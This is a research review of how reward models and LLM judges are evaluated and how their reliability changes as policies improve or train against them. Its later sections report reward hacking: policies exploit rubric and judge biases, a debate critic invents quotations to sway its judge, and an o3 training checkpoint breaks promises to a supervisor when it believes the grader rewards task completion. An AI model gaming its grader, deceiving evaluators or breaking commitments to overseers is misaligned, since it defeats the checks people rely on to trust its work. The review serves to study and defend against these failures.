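There is only weak evidence that preference models with higher benchmark scores train better policies. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and the performance of trained policies on mathematics, code and safety tasks, but they had only four preference models and the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The correlation for the first version of RewardBench was 0.21. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training.

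Malik and colleagues ran a larger test covering two uses of preference models. In the first, a small language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each question, and each of 113 preference models selected the one it scored highest. The preference models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated strongly (0.87) with the quality of the answers they selected.

In the second, they trained the same policy with 17 of the preference models, using proximal policy optimization, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Nine preference models with benchmark scores from about 50% to 69% each raised that average to around 60. The model with the highest benchmark score, 73%, raised it only to 54.5. Very bad preference models made the policy worse, so the benchmark can filter those out, but it could not rank the decent ones.

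The highest-scoring preference model did badly because it came from a different branch of the Llama family than the policy. Training worked best when the preference model and the policy came from the same line and had seen similar prompts. But Lu et al. and Goel et al. found that related judges are more lenient toward a policy's mistakes, so a related model may be better for training the policy and worse for evaluating it.

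Even the correlation of 0.87 may not hold for strong policies. Malik and colleagues chose a weak policy because stronger ones got too many of their 16 answers right, which left little for a good preference model to improve and made the results less informative.

### Agreement with people, and unstable rankings

MT-Bench measures whether a judge agrees with human experts about which of two chatbot answers is better. Norman and colleagues included it, along with JudgeBench and the original RewardBench, in a study of about 541,000 judgments. On the 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons, the 21 judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51, or 33 to 41 points lower than the raw agreement rates.

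The researchers attribute this fall to chance agreement, but chance explains only part of it. MT-Bench has three possible verdicts (A, B or a tie). If all three were equally common, chance agreement would be one-third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The best judge's kappa of 0.51 implies agreement of about 67%. This is probably because the raw percentages leave out ties and kappa includes them. If so, roughly half of the fall reflects disagreement over which answers are equally good. Disagreement over ties is a weakness, but a milder one than being barely better than a coin toss at picking the better answer.

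The judges' rankings changed a lot from one benchmark to another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and 19th or 20th on JudgeBench (the study gives both), and eleven of the 21 judges moved by four places or more. One cause is that the judges' kappas on MT-Bench are so close that a tiny difference can move a judge several places. The other is that agreeing with people about chat is a different skill from finding the correct answer. Across GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, which span two years, kappa barely changed on MT-Bench (0.45, 0.45 and 0.46) but nearly doubled on JudgeBench (0.31, 0.49 and 0.61).

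Giving the same verdict on repeated runs doesn't make a judge reliable. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts when rerun, but swapping the order of the answers changed 37% of its verdicts on JudgeBench.

### Yes-or-no labels and graded scores

The form of the verdict matters as well as the domain. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a project of the research organisation RAND, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges of altered texts. Some alterations, such as new spacing or a paraphrase, should not have changed the verdict, while others reversed the correct verdict.

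The judges' average scores ranged from 61% to 74% on one set of yes-or-no safety questions and from 63% to 79% on another. On school essays graded from 1 to 6, they ranged from 37% to 53%. Dev and colleagues conclude that judges that look stable on yes-or-no labels perform worse when they have to give graded scores.

Guessing accounts for much of the difference between the essay and safety scores. A random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but a sixth of the time on a six-point scale. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the essay scores run from 0.25 to 0.44, and the safety scores from 0.21 to 0.48 on one set and 0.27 to 0.57 on the other. By this measure, the judges were about equally mediocre at both tasks.

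Exact matching is also harsh on a judge that gives a 4 instead of a 5. On essays written to fit each grade, the judges' grades correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with the intended ones and were off by less than half a point on average. Such a judge might rank essays well and still be a poor choice for enforcing a pass mark. But in one test that changed only the spacing, the average error was 1.0 to 1.7 points. Most of these tests used ten texts, too few for fine comparisons between judges.

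The harness also includes records of AI agents at work. The researchers edited 16 of these records so that the agent breaks a rule. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the violations, and the other three judges missed two each.

### What fixed answers can show

The answers in a benchmark never change, so scores can rise only because judges have improved or because they saw some of the questions in training. By this measure, judges have improved greatly, and reasoning has helped. With the same prompt, o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 19 points on JudgeBench, and more reasoning added ten points to o3-mini's score. Small preference models improved too. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model rose from 62% in its first version to 80% in its second, about the same as o3-mini with high reasoning.

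These results don't show that judges are keeping pace with current models. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote every answer in JudgeBench, so when Claude Opus 4.6 scores 94% there, it is checking a much weaker model, often on questions it could answer by itself. Scalable oversight needs judges that can check models stronger than themselves.

Li (2026) explains in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* that a score on a fixed set of labelled outputs depends only on the judge and those outputs, so it cannot reflect mistakes the judge would make on a new policy's outputs. Retesting on the set can detect a change in the judge, but not whether the judge is still accurate on new work. In Li's data on coding agents, judges accepted more failed patches from more capable agents. Judges fine-tuned on older answers can also lose accuracy on newer models' answers while their scores on an old benchmark stay the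 same.

In a small test, Tan and colleagues rebuilt JudgeBench with answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had solved more of the original questions than GPT-4o. Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, and GPT-4o's from 56.6% to 53.9%. The new set has a larger share of knowledge questions, but reweighting the old scores to match its mix of domains lowers Claude's by only half a point. Most of Claude's drop probably comes from selecting questions that Claude itself answered inconsistently. The result is still a serious concern for anyone who wants a model to check its own work or that of an equally able model.

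*Reasoning Jury* (2026), a harder test of current judges, had models look for faulty steps in written reasoning, with their own reasoning set to high. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5 on a balanced F1 measure, while GPT-5.4, which was well behind both on JudgeBench, scored 83.9. Claude found only 62.5% of the faults, so a judge with a near-perfect JudgeBench score can still miss more than a third of the errors in an argument. These figures don't measure a decline, because finding a faulty step is a different task from choosing between two answers.

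The way benchmark makers produce wrong answers may also lead benchmarks to overstate judges' accuracy. Malik and colleagues found that preference models had more trouble with factual errors that models made naturally than with errors the researchers had asked for. Their factuality set contains both kinds, while the chat questions in RM-Bench rely on deliberately inserted errors. Malik and colleagues also discarded about 30% of their factuality items because two language models disagreed about the right answer, which probably removed some of the hardest cases.

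Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones, because a judge that can't tell a 2024 model's working code from its broken code is unlikely to do better with code from a stronger model. If a judge scores well, the next step is to repeat Tan and colleagues' procedure with answers from the policy it will judge. This requires questions that have known answers and that the policy sometimes gets wrong. Such questions become scarcer as policies improve.

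## Preference models facing newer models and training pressure

The answers a judge sees in use change for two reasons. Developers release better models, which are harder to judge because they happen to make different mistakes from the ones the judge learned to spot. Training a policy on the judge's scores also selects for the judge's errors, so the policy moves towards answers that the judge overrates.

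### Judges trained on older models' answers

*On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how better models affect LLM judges fine-tuned to compare two answers in writing. Preference models also learn from labelled pairs, so they may well have the same trouble with better models, but the study didn't test them.

The researchers sorted nine open-weight models into a weak group and a mostly newer strong group. The weak models solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and the strong models solved 42% to 50%. Each test pair contained one right and one wrong answer from the same model. The researchers trained judges from three base models using three recipes. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches the judge to imitate correct judgments written by a teacher model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains it to favour a correct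 judgment over an incorrect one. The third recipe combines the two.

Call a judge trained on weak models' answers the old judge and one trained on strong models' answers the new judge. The two main measures are

future-proofing = old judge's accuracy on strong answers − old judge's accuracy on weak answers,

refresh advantage = new judge's accuracy on strong answers − old judge's accuracy on strong answers.

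Backward compatibility is the new judge's accuracy on weak answers minus the old judge's. All figures in the table are percentage points.

| Base model and recipe | Future-proofing | Refresh advantage | Backward compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | −4.1 | +0.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | −5.5 | +7.0 | +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both | −3.2 | +4.0 | −0.9 |
| Ministral-8B, SFT | −4.0 | +2.0 | −3.3 |
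| Ministral-8B, DPO | −1.6 | +4.3 | +0.7 |
| Ministral-8B, both | −3.5 | +7.6 | +2.1 |
| Mistral-24B, SFT | −0.9 | +1.1 | −1.6 |
| Mistral-24B, DPO | −3.2 | +4.4 | −2.3 |
| Mistral-24B, both | −6.2 | +5.9 | −2.9 |

Every old judge lost accuracy on strong answers, and every new judge did better on them than the old one. In six of the nine cases, the new judge was more accurate on strong answers than the old judge was on weak ones. On weak answers, the new judges stayed within about three points of the old ones, so a developer could replace an old judge without much harm to comparisons with earlier models.

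Harder questions may explain part of the old judges' losses. A question counted only if a model got it right on some attempts and wrong on others, which removed many hard questions from the weak models' set and many easy ones from the strong models' set. The old judges therefore faced harder questions as well as better answers. The refresh advantage is the cleaner measure because it compares both judges on the same test.

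New questions lowered the judges' performance more than new models did. Of the 18 judges, 17 did worse on answers to questions absent from their training than on new answers to questions they had trained on, and the largest drop was 10.2 points. A company that tests its judge on familiar questions will overestimate how well the judge handles new ones.

### Training against a preference model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the standard account of what happens when a policy trains against a judge. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so the researchers used a preference model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its score as true quality. They trained smaller preference models on its verdicts on pairs of answers, then optimised a policy against each one. The policy's score from the smaller model kept rising,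 while its true quality rose and then fell.

Their formulas depend on how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures the difference between the old and new distributions of answers, in units called nats, and d is its square root. In best-of-n sampling, where the judge picks one of n answers, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in true quality is

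R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling,

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α describes the early improvement and β how fast the judge's errors reduce it. Under best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak comes at a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. At 60,000 samples, the most that Gao and colleagues drew, a third of the peak gain would be lost.

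Larger preference models and more training data both gave better results. A larger policy gained less from training but did not exploit the judge more. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters reached peak quality at almost the same divergence. This is mildly reassuring about stronger policies, but it covers only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also considered these models too weak to manipulate a judge on purpose, and warned that their laws might not hold for models that could.

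Overoptimization can occur even without a separate preference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO, which train the policy directly on preference pairs.

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the outcome of training depends on the judge's accuracy among the very best answers, because optimisation pushes the policy towards them. A judge could be right about most answers and still misjudge the best ones, which may help explain why RewardBench 2 scores did not predict how the decent preference models would rank by their results in training.

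### Rubrics and LLM judges as rewards

More recent work trains policies on the verdicts of LLM judges, often with a rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) did this for medicine and science in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B deciding which rubric criteria each answer met. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then checked the verdicts.

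At each checkpoint, the researchers measured what share of the criteria the judge had newly marked as met were rejected by the whole panel. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it showed no upward trend, staying between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science. When policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters were trained in medicine with GPT-4o-mini, the share rose in nearly the same way as for the 7-billion-parameter policy, which fits Gao and colleagues' result on policy size.

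The better judge still applied a flawed rubric. After a policy was trained in medicine with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the panel preferred it to the untrained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without one. The trained policy's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for containing something, and under 9% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding faults. Listing what a good medical answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The panel can be wrong, and its preference for shorter answers may be partly a matter of taste, but Mahmoud and colleagues also found that incorrect claims became more common.

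Real judges have many biases at once, which makes it hard to see which one a policy is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore planted one bias at a time, such as a bonus for answers that praise themselves. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and health questions, with four biases in each. The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight cases, starting between steps 68 and 478. In health, training with the self-praise bonus lowered the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. Exploitation began sooner when the favoured feature already tended to appear in good answers. Such a bias is also hard for developers to notice because it seems at first to reward quality.

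In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on school math word problems against judges that saw no reference answer. Across 12 combinations of policy and judge, average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than four points, although the judges generally accepted more answers. With a 3-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's acceptance rate rose from 57% to 91% while its accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. A 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one solution in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31.

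As a control, Wang rewarded the policies for true correctness instead. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges had caused its lack of progress. The smaller policy showed no clear gain, so its flat accuracy may have had other causes. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less in the end, but 12 combinations are too few to show whether exploitation depends on the judge's own quality or on its lead over the policy. If the lead matters, judges have to improve as fast as policies to keep exploitation from growing.

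*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) found a larger gap when a model was trained through self-play against a judge that had no reference answers. The model's accuracy stayed near 20%, while the judge's estimate of it ended up 74 points too high. The paper attributes this to a blind spot that such judges share, and predicts that a stronger or more varied set of judges would miss the same errors.

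One possible defence is to have a second model criticise each answer before the judge decides. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested this in mathematics and found that extra rounds of debate helped more when the judge was weak. But with a weak judge, the critic also learned to cheat by inventing quotations from the answer, and it easily swayed the judge.

### Policies that pursue the grader's approval

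A policy can exploit a judge without having any internal representation of it. A policy that infers which outputs its judge scores highly is a more serious problem, because it could adapt to a new judge without finding each weakness by trial and error.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looked for this tendency in OpenAI's o3. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers intend behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

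The researchers separated the two by changing the model's beliefs. They fine-tuned two copies on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards one coding style and users who prefer another. For the other copy, they swapped the preferences. If G is the grader, D the other party, f one style and not-f its alternative, the measure is

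rate of f when G prefers f and D prefers not-f − rate of f when G prefers not-f and D prefers f.

A positive result means the model favors the grader. The main results use log-odds instead of raw rates so that shifts can still show up in styles that are already very common or very rare. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party. The method usually identified the right party, though a model trained to please users scored slightly towards the grader in three of four tests.

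They then applied it to four checkpoints from an o3 training run for capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The shift toward the grader was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but the evidence was mixed on two of the other main tests.

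In the promise task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but can then finish the job only by using it. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Changing the description of the grader therefore shifted the rate of broken promises by 78 percentage points late in training and 16 early on.

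These figures do not describe the public version of o3, and the grader in the documents was an automated code grader, not a preference model. Still, the result is relevant to any judge that supplies a reward. Gao and colleagues' smooth curves describe a policy that drifts into a judge's errors, and a policy that aims for the judge's approval may not follow them. Such a policy could also do well in evaluations merely because it has inferred what the evaluator wants.

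### What retraining the judge requires

Developers can retrain a judge as the models it evaluates change. This works fairly well when the newer models are simply better. Singh and colleagues took judges trained with DPO on weak answers and trained them further on strong ones. On strong answers, the updated Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B judges came within a point of judges trained only on strong answers, while the Llama judge fell 3.3 points short. The researchers already had the correct answer to every question, so producing new labels took almost no effort.

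When the policy trains against the judge, retraining helps less. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if developers split a total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new judge for each. Every round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so the total is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

Retraining therefore adds βd log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. Retraining doesn't fix errors that already limit the early improvement, which α reflects. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round.

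In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds with small models, again using a larger preference model in place of people. Each round added new labels on the latest policy's answers. With only one round, true quality collapsed to below its starting level once the divergence passed about 200 nats. After four rounds it stayed above that level, but most methods gained little after the third and some over-optimisation remained. Pooling the labels from every round worked best. Restarting the policy from its original state each round also helped, because an over-optimised policy was hard to repair.

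The number of labels matters too. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved an upper bound on the gain in true quality that a set of comparisons can support:

gain ≤ σ √(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the spread in true quality, K the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The safe amount of optimisation thus grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If pM rises from 1,000 to 100,000, the most that the data can support rises by about 27%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form fitted the results closely.

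The proof assumes that developers choose which answers to compare without knowing anything about their quality. Retraining breaks that assumption because the new pairs come from a policy that earlier labels have already improved. Labels on the current policy's answers may therefore be more useful than the bound implies. *EvoRS* (2026) likewise argues that developers should test a reward on the policy's current answers.

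Those labels need a source outside the training loop. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that systems in which a model generates its own rewards often fail without human preference data. Rewriting the judge's instructions is a weak substitute. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), six rounds of adjustment raised a code-quality judge's exact agreement with expert labels on 54 software repositories from 46% to only 52%. The one change that beat the earlier ceiling was making the judge write its reasons before its score, with the rubric unchanged.

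The best result for continually retraining the judge comes from *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026). Its judge learns to tell trusted reference answers from the policy's own, and keeps training as the policy improves. Policies trained this way matched or beat those trained on mechanically checked rewards in arithmetic, code and chemistry. The method needs no preference labels, but it does need good reference answers, and it rewards the policy for resembling them. On abstracts for medical research grants, the policy was better than strong frontier models at fooling human experts, but this doesn't show that the proposed research was good.

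When a task has no known answers, new ground truth usually comes from experts judging the newest model's output. Gao and colleagues noted that their experiments left out the gap between what labellers choose and what people really want. Retraining on more labels of the same kind cannot close that gap. If physicians overlook a certain kind of mistake in a new model's medical advice, a judge retrained on their verdicts will learn to overlook it too.

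## Correctness verifiers compared with preference models

The most direct way to compare verifiers with preference models is to have each pick the best of many answers to the same question. This leaves out the effects of training against a judge, since the model that writes the answers doesn't change.

### Coverage and selection

*Single-sample accuracy* is the share of questions that the policy gets right with one answer. *Coverage* is the share for which at least one of its sampled answers is right. *Selected accuracy* is the share for which the judge picks a right answer. The share of the gap that the judge recovers is

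(selected accuracy − single-sample accuracy) / (coverage − single-sample accuracy).

Suppose a policy has 60% single-sample accuracy and 90% coverage, and a judge's choices are right on 70% of questions. The judge recovers (70 − 60) / (90 − 60), or one third, of the gap. A judge that picks at random recovers nothing, and one that does worse than random gets a negative score.

*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) argues for also measuring how often the judge picks a right answer when one is available. In the example this is 70/90, or 78%, which is well above one third, but picking at random would give 67%.

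Drawing more answers raises coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples, much more reliably than it raises the accuracy of the answer finally selected. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 98% coverage on a set of competition mathematics problems, while its most common answer was right only about 43% of the time. Coverage also overstates ability on multiple-choice questions, because 100 random guesses among ten options will almost certainly include the right one. Part of the gap between coverage and selected accuracy on such questions may therefore be luck.

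### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the benefit of judging formally. Let J(f) be the average quality of model f's answers, which for questions with a right answer is its accuracy. Let f[w(û_g)] be the same model's answers after reweighting them by judge g's scores, for example by discarding every answer below a threshold. The generation-verification gap is

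gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f).

If f and g are the same model, a positive gap means the model could improve by training on the answers it approves. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the distance to a perfect score, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 75%.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same name for a different quantity, coverage minus selected accuracy. In the example above, the gap is 10 points by the first definition, where higher is better, and 20 points by the second, where lower is better. The rest of this section uses the first definition.

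Song and colleagues had base models from 2024 and earlier judge 128 of their own answers to each question. In the smallest models, the gap was zero or negative for nearly every judging method. On trivia questions, it was below one point for every size of Qwen2, although the largest version answered 41% of them correctly. They argue that a model has either learned a fact or it hasn't, so checking adds nothing.

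On small Sudoku puzzles, only the largest models benefited from filtering, even though checking a finished grid is much easier than filling one in. Filtering raised Qwen2-72B's accuracy from 9% to 26%, while smaller models apparently couldn't reason well enough even to check. The gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds of training a model on answers it had approved. When the judge and the policy were different models, the gap grew with the judge's capability and shrank with the policy's. *Variation in Verification* later found much the same pattern.

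### Recognising a fact and recalling it

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) complicate the result on trivia in *The Future of Facts*. They fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. During later training on unrelated facts, they lost the ability to produce the answer much faster than the ability to recognise it.

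Models are therefore better at checking a fact than stating it only at an intermediate level of exposure, because a model that has seen too little about the fact can do neither and one that has seen plenty can do both. The researchers found the same pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, using records that differ in how much people write about them. Both models did well at stating and checking recent closing values of the S&P 500 stock index, but neither did well at both tasks for winning lottery numbers from any year.

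NBA scores fell in between. For games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score half the time, but it accepted 80% of right scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. If it judged one right and one wrong score separately, it would accept only the right one about 70% of the time (0.80 × 0.88) and accept both about 10% of the time. More reasoning effort made little difference to how well it gave scores or judged them.

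After the researchers replaced an answer in the training data, the open models gave only the new answer but accepted both the old and the new one as correct. A judge may therefore approve an outdated claim that it would not make itself.

The two studies probably reach different results on factual questions because their wrong answers have different sources. Song and colleagues' models judged their own mistakes, which presumably looked plausible to them, while Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers. When a judge chooses among a policy's answers, the wrong ones come from the policy, so the trivia result is the better guide if the judge and the policy have learned the same facts. Checking can help more if the judge has learned facts that the policy hasn't.

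### Results by domain

*Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces JETTS, a benchmark that tests whether judges can improve a policy's answers. In its reranking task, the judge picks the best of ten answers from one policy. Nine are random samples, and one comes from greedy decoding, in which the policy always takes its most likely next word. The judge's score is the share of the gap it recovers relative to the greedy answer. Greedy answers tend to be better than random samples, so a judge that picks at random scores below zero, at −0.19.

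The best of ten LLM judges recovered 18% of the gap, and the best of three preference models recovered 11%. But the preference models had at most 27 billion parameters, and every LLM judge with fewer than 70 billion parameters did worse than the best preference model. LLM judges with about 8 billion parameters recovered 4% or less.

Both kinds of judge helped most with instruction following and somewhat less with mathematics, and they usually made code worse than the greedy answer. The gains in instruction following are less impressive than they look because they came from AlpacaEval, where another language model decides which answer is better. On IFEval, where a program checks the constraints, judges did not help on average. In mathematics, no judge reliably beat taking the most common final answer.

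JETTS also tests judges in beam search, where they choose among unfinished solutions after each line. The best LLM judge recovered 14% of the gap, while a verifier with only 7 billion parameters that scores each step recovered 20%. In the critique task, the policy rewrites its answer after reading the judge's comments, and no judge improved results beyond greedy decoding and reranking. The judges often praised wrong answers for being easy to follow or criticized the style of correct ones.

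*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* introduced the Preference Proxy Evaluations benchmark. Part of it pairs a right answer with a wrong one from the same policy. The table gives pairwise accuracy for two preference models and two LLM judges.

| Judge | General knowledge | Mathematics | Graduate science | Code | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B (preference model) | 77% | 79% | 59% | 68% | 62% |
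| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B (preference model) | 62% | 68% | 55% | 74% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (LLM judge) | 81% | 86% | 63% | 54% | 58% |
| GPT-4o-mini (LLM judge) | 71% | 81% | 57% | 54% | 56% |

Claude was the best judge of knowledge and mathematics, while the preference models were better at judging code and instruction following. The prompt mattered as much as the choice of judge. Claude's accuracy in mathematics fell from 86% to 63% with a different prompt. Always choosing the longer answer was right on only 31% of the code pairs, so a judge that favors longer answers will do badly on code.

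A judge can beat chance on pairs and still choose worse programs than greedy decoding would produce, so the preference models' scores on code need not conflict with JETTS. The preference models have probably lost their lead in code by now. All these judges date from 2024, and o3-mini with high reasoning judged every pair correctly in JudgeBench's small coding set.

### Written verdicts and step-level scores

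The judges in these comparisons differ both in the labels they learned from and in whether they write out their reasoning. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) isolated the second difference in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* by training every judge on correctness. Some judges gave numbers directly, while *generative* judges wrote out their reasoning first. Each type had one version that judged the whole solution and one that judged every step.

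In mathematics, generative verifiers beat numerical ones, and numerical verifiers did better when they scored each step rather than the whole solution. Across 14 subjects, the advantage of scoring steps disappeared. Generative verifiers that judged the whole solution were the most reliable and helped in every subject, but those that judged each step were not competitive.

A verifier that checks each step is more likely to reject a correct solution if the solution is long. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of sound steps and rejects any solution with a flagged step. If its mistakes are independent, it will accept 82% of correct solutions with 10 steps but only 36% of those with 50. It will also reject a solution in which the policy makes a mistake and then corrects it. Outside mathematics, the step labels came from another language model, so the training data included that model's errors.

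Training a generative verifier on correctness can make it much better at picking right answers. In *AgentV-RL* (2026), an untrained Llama 3.1 8B judge picked a right answer on 47% of competition problems when choosing from 32 answers, and on 45% when choosing from 128. A verifier built on a similar Llama model and rewarded for correct verdicts did so on 60% and 61%. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters to choose among candidates, and its choices were consistently better than taking the most common answer. The gains were larger and more reliable in mathematics than in code.

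A verifier that classifies answers accurately can still be poor at choosing between them. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) studied translations of problems into a formal language that a program can solve. Its generative verifier scored about 0.96 on a measure of how reliably correct translations get higher scores than wrong ones, compared with 0.80 for the best numerical judge. Using it to choose among eight translations raised accuracy only from 58% to 64%. When answers to many problems are pooled, a judge can do well partly by recognising which problems are easy, but this doesn't help it choose between answers to the same problem.

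Generative verifiers also take a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues averaged ten written verdicts for every answer in their 14-subject test. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) found that hybrid methods built on numerical verifiers were at least as accurate as generative verifiers at practical compute budgets.

*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to give an LLM judge some of the precision of a numerical one without any training. Ordinary LLM judges gave both attempts the same score in 27% of comparisons on a benchmark of computer tasks. The researchers instead averaged all the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge assigned to it. Pairwise accuracy rose from 73.1% with the coarsest scoring scale to 77.5% with the finest.

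### Combining weak verifiers

Saad-Falcon and colleagues built Weaver, which combines 33 preference models and LLM judges of up to 72 billion parameters. They tested it on 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | Competition mathematics | Graduate science | College knowledge | Professional knowledge | Average | Share of gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 78.0% | 42.9% | 82.6% | 69.9% | 68.4% | 0% |
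| Most common answer | 83.0% | 47.4% | 84.1% | 74.4% | 72.2% | 16% |
| Top preference model on RewardBench | 78.2% | 49.7% | 86.0% | 77.0% | 72.7% | 18% |
| Plain average of ten preference models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 88.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% | 3% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 94.9% | 90.2% | 87.7% | 82% |
| Coverage | 98.6% | 81.0% | 96.0% | 92.0% | 91.9% | 100% |

The single preference model recovered about a third of the gap on professional knowledge but only 1% in mathematics, where counting answers recovered 24%. Averaging ten preference models was worse than using the best one.

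Weaver does better because it weights its verifiers by accuracy. It turns each score into a yes-or-no vote, drops the least useful verifiers, and estimates how accurate the others are from how often they agree. It needs the right answers to only about 1% of the questions to do this. The method assumes that the verifiers' mistakes are independent once the truth is known. This can be far from true. The nine judges on Kohli's panel were worth about two independent ones. Verifiers that make the same mistakes agree often, so Weaver may overestimate their accuracy.

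A later check supports the result in mathematics but not in science. Iyengar used Weaver's published scores for answers from Llama 3.1 70B. Picking the answer with the highest score was right on 86% to 93% of the mathematics questions, depending on the number of answers. On graduate science it was right on about 43%, compared with 46% to 49% for a single call to an LLM judge. Iyengar used an older Llama model, a larger set of science questions and at most 64 answers, but those differences hardly seem enough to explain the drop from 72%. Weaver's gain in science therefore needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

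### How accepted errors cap the gain

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) examines repeatedly sampling answers from a model until a verifier accepts one. If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, no number of attempts can raise accuracy above a fixed limit.

Iyengar gives an exact formula for one question, N independent answers and a random choice among those the verifier accepts. As before, p is the policy's accuracy (here on that one question), a the acceptance rate for correct answers and e the error detection rate. The chance that the verifier accepts any given answer is s = pa + (1 − p)(1 − e), and

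selected accuracy = (pa / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

The first factor is the share of accepted answers that are correct. The second is the chance that the verifier accepts at least one answer, which approaches 1 as N grows, so the product approaches pa / s. The table uses p = 30%, a = 90% and e = 80%.

| Number of answers | Coverage | Selected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 27.0% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 57.9% |
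| 16 | 99.7% | 65.8% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 65.9% |

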